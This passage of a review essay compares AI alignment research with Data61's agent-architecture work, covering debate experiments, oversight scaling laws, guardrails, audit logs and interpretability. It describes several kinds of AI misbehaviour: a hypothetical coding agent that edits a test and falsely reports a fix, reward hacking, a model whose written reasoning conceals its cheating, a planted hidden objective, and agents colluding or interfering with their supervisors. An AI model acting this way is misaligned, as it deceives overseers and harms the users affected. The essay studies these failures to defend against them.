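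Some experimenters avoid this by assigning the debaters opposite answers, so one has to defend 595 whether or not it believes that answer. If it doesn't, it may argue poorly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) presents evidence, from subjective questions, that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold.

### What the experiments found

Debate has helped human judges correct some mistaken beliefs, but their individual accuracy remained poor. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. By design, about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score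 50%. In a comparison called consultancy, where a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported more encouraging results. Debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, and AI judges role-playing particular kinds of people reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

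Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, which is close to what agents do in the Data61 pattern. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. In diverse panels, the opposite happened. This is a good reason for an architect who uses debate between agents to choose different models over copies of one.

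In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and the weaker model gave a verdict. In three pairs, the critic improved the verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise objections without checking them. Five pairs are not many, but the finding fits the gem example, where a correct objection is useless unless the judge redoes the sum. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

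These experiments used finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate in training, where Irving and colleagues meant it to be used. They used rewards from a weaker AI judge to train a model to solve maths problems. Without debate, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. They then had the same model also play a critic with opposite rewards. If six of eight judge votes favoured a solution, for example, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the rewards came from the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two figures.

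The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think a model trained with debate will probably learn to exploit its judge unless developers restrict the players. The judge's errors were measurable because the maths problems had known answers, but developers will often lack such answers in the work where they most need debate.

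A larger gap in ability makes oversight harder. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play games in which one side tries to evade supervision and the other tries to prevent it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points lower has about one chance in eleven of winning. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseer is 400 points below the system it supervises in general ability, allowing for intermediate models that each supervise a stronger one. The success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in finding hidden flaws planted in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape. The debate estimate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced agents might work together to deceive the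 judge.

### Where the two literatures meet

Liu and colleagues mention the same danger in their introduction, where they cite a 2024 survey of alignment problems by Usman Anwar and others for the risk that agents working in the same system may collude or fail together (correlated failures). But they don't list either risk among the drawbacks of their voting, role-based or debate patterns, where an architect choosing between them would look. Tice and colleagues cite the same survey for the idea that a model might adopt sandbagging as an instrumental goal.

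Both papers also refer to Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's software for testing language models. Liu and colleagues list it as a known use of their agent evaluator pattern, and Tice and colleagues used it to build their experiment with Mistral Large. Tice and colleagues also cite the "Swiss cheese" paper by Xu's colleagues when they recommend their noise test as one of several layers of defence. They take from it the general idea of layered protection, not a particular guardrail design.

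AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom collaborate. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers in these fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. However, about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so their topics are less divided than their collaborations.

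The sample covers machine learning, language processing and specialist ethics and safety conferences, but not the software architecture conferences where Xu has published, so the percentages do not measure Data61's contacts. However, Roytburg and Miller describe one obstacle that also appears in the Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue, which is that engineers find many ethical recommendations too vague to implement. Every author of the two agent papers was at Data61, so their co-authorship is as self-contained as that of the fields in the study.

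## What does each approach leave out that the other could supply?

The Data61 papers describe in detail how to record and restrict what an agent does, but give little help in finding out why the model does it. Alignment researchers study those causes, but mostly leave it to others to decide who is responsible for a failure and how the people it harmed can get redress.

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to fix a program that ignores a 10% discount. A test expects a price of $90, but the program returns $100. The agent changes the test to expect $100, reruns it and reports that all tests pass, while the program continues to overcharge customers.

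### What the logs record

The agent reference architecture by Lu and colleagues includes a "black box recorder". It records the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model, the external tools and the guardrails, with a time and location for each entry. Lu and colleagues suggest keeping the entries as evidence in a "blockchain-based immutable log".

*Everything is Context* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a whole system. A language model retains nothing once a session ends, and it can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so other software has to choose what to show it. Many systems don't record that choice. Xu and colleagues arrange everything the model might need as files, including documents, tools, earlier conversations and notes by human experts.

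They divide the agent's own records into three kinds. The history is permanent and contains every input, output and intermediate reasoning step, with the time, source and model version. The memory contains summaries and facts drawn from the history. It can change, but each item refers back to its source. Scratchpads hold working notes for a single task. For each request, a component called the Context Constructor selects the relevant files and lists what it included, what it left out and why.

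With these records, an investigator could find the edit to the test and see who or what made it. If the list shows that the Constructor left out the discount policy to save space, then the model never saw the policy, and the selection software needs fixing.

The design continues Xu's blockchain work, in which parties who do not trust each other rely on a shared record that none of them can secretly change. In both, readers can check that nobody altered an entry after it was written, but they can't tell from the record whether the entry was true. If the agent writes "corrected an outdated test", the history will preserve that sentence even if it is false.

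Xu and colleagues do include a check on the content, a Context Evaluator that compares the model's output with its sources and asks for human review when confidence is low or it finds a contradiction. In the shop's case there may be no contradiction, because the altered test passes, as the agent reports. The Evaluator could then save "discount bug fixed" to memory as a fact for later sessions. The paper demonstrates the system with a chatbot that remembers its users and an assistant for the code-hosting site GitHub. These demonstrations show that the design can be built, but they don't measure how often an investigator could use the records to find the cause of a failure.

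Agents have sometimes interfered with the systems that supervise them, so the history must also be out of the agent's reach. Xu and colleagues provide access controls for this. These controls will matter more if the group carries out its plan to let agents reorganise their own files.

### Does the written reasoning give the real reason?

Changing the test could have been right. If the shop had ended the discount the week before, the test would have been out of date, and a good programmer would have changed it. The log would show the same edit whether or not the discount had ended.

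An investigator would naturally read the agent's written reasoning. That reasoning is evidence of why the agent acted only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects the process that produced the action. The reference architecture has an explainer, a component that describes the agent's abilities, its limits and the reasons for its outputs. Lu and colleagues concede that "verifying the explanations can be challenging" and don't propose a way to do it.

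A result from Google shows how training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair measure of how much the model cheated, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

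In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was one small run, and no Google product came from it. Even at the end of the penalized run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its cheating. The reasoning is therefore worth reading, but it is better evidence that a model cheated than that it didn't. If the coding agent writes that changing the test is easier than fixing the program, the investigator has an answer, but if it writes only that the test was outdated, the investigator still has to find out whether the discount had ended.

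The same pressure could weaken guardrails. Some of the Data61 designs check an agent's reasoning while it works, without retraining the model. But if a developer later penalised the flagged cases in training, the guardrail could gradually lose the evidence it depends on.

### How much do extra layers help?

The fullest Data61 account of guardrails is *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Xu's colleagues wrote without her. It reviews 32 studies and presents an architecture with many layers of protection. The name comes from accident research, where each safeguard is compared to a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

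A layer can protect a particular quality, such as privacy. It can also check one stage of the work, from the user's prompt to the final result, or one part of the agent, such as its goals, plans, memory or tools. The architecture offers 13 kinds of action, including blocking, filtering, retrying, isolating a component and calling in a person. For the coding agent, a simple rule against editing test files would be effective whatever the agent's reason for trying. But the agent could then add a line to the program that returns $90 for exactly the purchase in the test. A guardrail that checks only whether the tests pass would accept this.

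Shamsujjoha and colleagues say that the holes "are positioned differently across layers", so one layer often covers a gap in another. The whole design's benefit depends on this assumption, and they leave validating it in real operation to later work.

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose the shop has three checks, each of which misses 10% of altered tests. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss 0.1³ of the cases, or 1 in 1,000. If instead a fifth of each check's misses have the same cause, perhaps because all three checks treat a passing test as proof that the program works, that cause alone lets 2% of the cases through. Each check's other misses, 8% of the cases, overlap only by chance, so all three checks miss about 0.02 + 0.08³ of the cases, or 1 in 49. Adding a fourth check with the same flaw cannot bring the rate below 1 in 50.

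*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which safety techniques always fail together. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would then be no better than one, whereas if their failures were independent, all ten would fail in only one in ten billion cases.

Software engineers have known for decades that it is hard to make programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain. The experiment tested the assumption behind N-version programming, that separately written versions fail independently. Lu and colleagues recommend a form of N-version programming for agents, using several different foundation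 models.

Language models have a similar problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Answering exam-style questions is very different from noticing an altered test, so the 60% figure can't be used directly in the shop's calculation. It is still relevant because many guardrails are language models. Llama Guard, which Liu and colleagues list as a known use of the guardrail pattern, is a foundation model that Meta trained further to recognise risky prompts and outputs.

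More recent papers are cautious about guardrails. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes layered guardrails as standard industrial practice, but says they give mainly empirical assurance and rarely guarantee safety. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering an agent's actions usually cannot make it safe if its task is badly defined and it has access to too many tools. The paper also points out that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety, and the same is true of a tamper-proof log.

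### What interpretability could add

A check on a model's internals would be valuable because it could fail for different reasons from a check on its output. Shamsujjoha and colleagues list interpretability among the 14 qualities of a good guardrail, but they use the word to mean that people can understand what the guardrail did, such as why a health chatbot withheld some advice.

Dung and Mai examine seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might make them fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and using a weaker model to train a stronger one share almost all of their weaknesses. Representation engineering, their example of an interpretability-based method, has different weaknesses. It finds patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. It does not require anyone to judge a difficult answer, so it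 might still work where a reviewer can no longer tell a good program from a bad one.

The method has weaknesses of its own. It may fail if the behaviour has no stable internal pattern, or if the model learned to deceive before researchers applied the method. Training a model with it could also make the model better at deceiving instead of less deceptive. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument and did not measure how often the methods fail together. They left monitoring during use out of the comparison, but they call such measures promising additions because they differ so much from training methods. That difference gives alignment researchers a reason to want the Data61 guardrails.

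The best practical demonstration is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models, a kind of grader, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its internal numbers and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not succeed.

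The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to understand. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so interpretability alone does not explain their success. They also knew there was something to find, whereas a company that buys a coding agent does not know whether the agent has a hidden objective. An inspection that finds nothing may have missed one.

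In the shop's case, a researcher might look for internal activity that appears when the agent treats a test as an obstacle, and check whether it is absent when a test is outdated. If the difference were reliable, researchers could use it to distinguish two edits that look identical in the log. The Marks experiment makes this a reasonable hope, though it involved finding one planted objective over several days, and this use would require checking every edit an agent makes.

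Most deployers could not try it anyway. The company behind the Luna tax assistant used GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so it was in the same position as the fourth team. Lu and colleagues consider cost, accuracy, security and competitive advantage when they discuss whether to use an external model, adapt one or train one in-house. They should also consider whether the deployer can examine the model. Published weights would allow this, but the deployer would also need staff who know what to look for, and few have them.

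### Who answers to the customers?

Even if a researcher found out exactly why the agent altered the test, the customers would still have paid too much. Lu and colleagues note that responsibility for an agent's actions may be shared among its owner, the model provider and the tool providers. A customer who complains could easily be sent from one to another. The black box recorder helps here because it can show which model version acted, through which tool and after what instruction.

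Alignment research offers less help with this. Højmark and colleagues, for example, define an aligned model by what its developers and users intend, which leaves out the shop's customers. Dung and Mai say they set aside the social side of safety to keep their analysis focused. This is reasonable in a technical paper, but somebody else then has to work out how a person affected by an agent can challenge what it did.

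In Zhu's small real example, the gym assistant removed another customer from the waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, adds that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it. The gym could use a log to identify that customer and restore the place. But even with a log, the customer might not know that an agent was involved, and nobody at the gym might have the authority to correct the mistake. The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue at least treats contestability as a principle that a team has to turn into requirements. Keeping a permanent log also creates a problem, because customers in some countries can ask a company to delete their data.

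Other decisions depend on local facts that the model's developer does not have. The shop has to decide which files the agent may change, whether a person must approve changes to tests, and who will read the log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has separate headings for risks from privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Alignment research mainly addresses the behaviour risks. When it released the guide, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, restrict their privileges, monitor them continuously and keep people in charge. The agency has also issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, so it now treats misalignment as a problem that ordinary organisations have to manage.

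Many deployers have little information for judging an agent's safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents on the market, found nine with no documented guardrails. Some of the nine may have guardrails that the companies never described, but a buyer has no way of knowing. The index also found that frontier companies and sellers of enterprise platforms define safety differently, which makes their claims hard to compare.

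Frontier laboratories now look beyond the model itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's alignment, safeguards during use, monitoring after release and independent external testing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends the Swiss cheese approach for general-purpose AI, including controls outside the model. This answers much of the engineers' complaint that evaluation stops at the model. The shop must still make its own decisions, because a laboratory that monitors its service for dangerous use has no way to know whether the shop has ended its discount, and will not refund the shop's customers.
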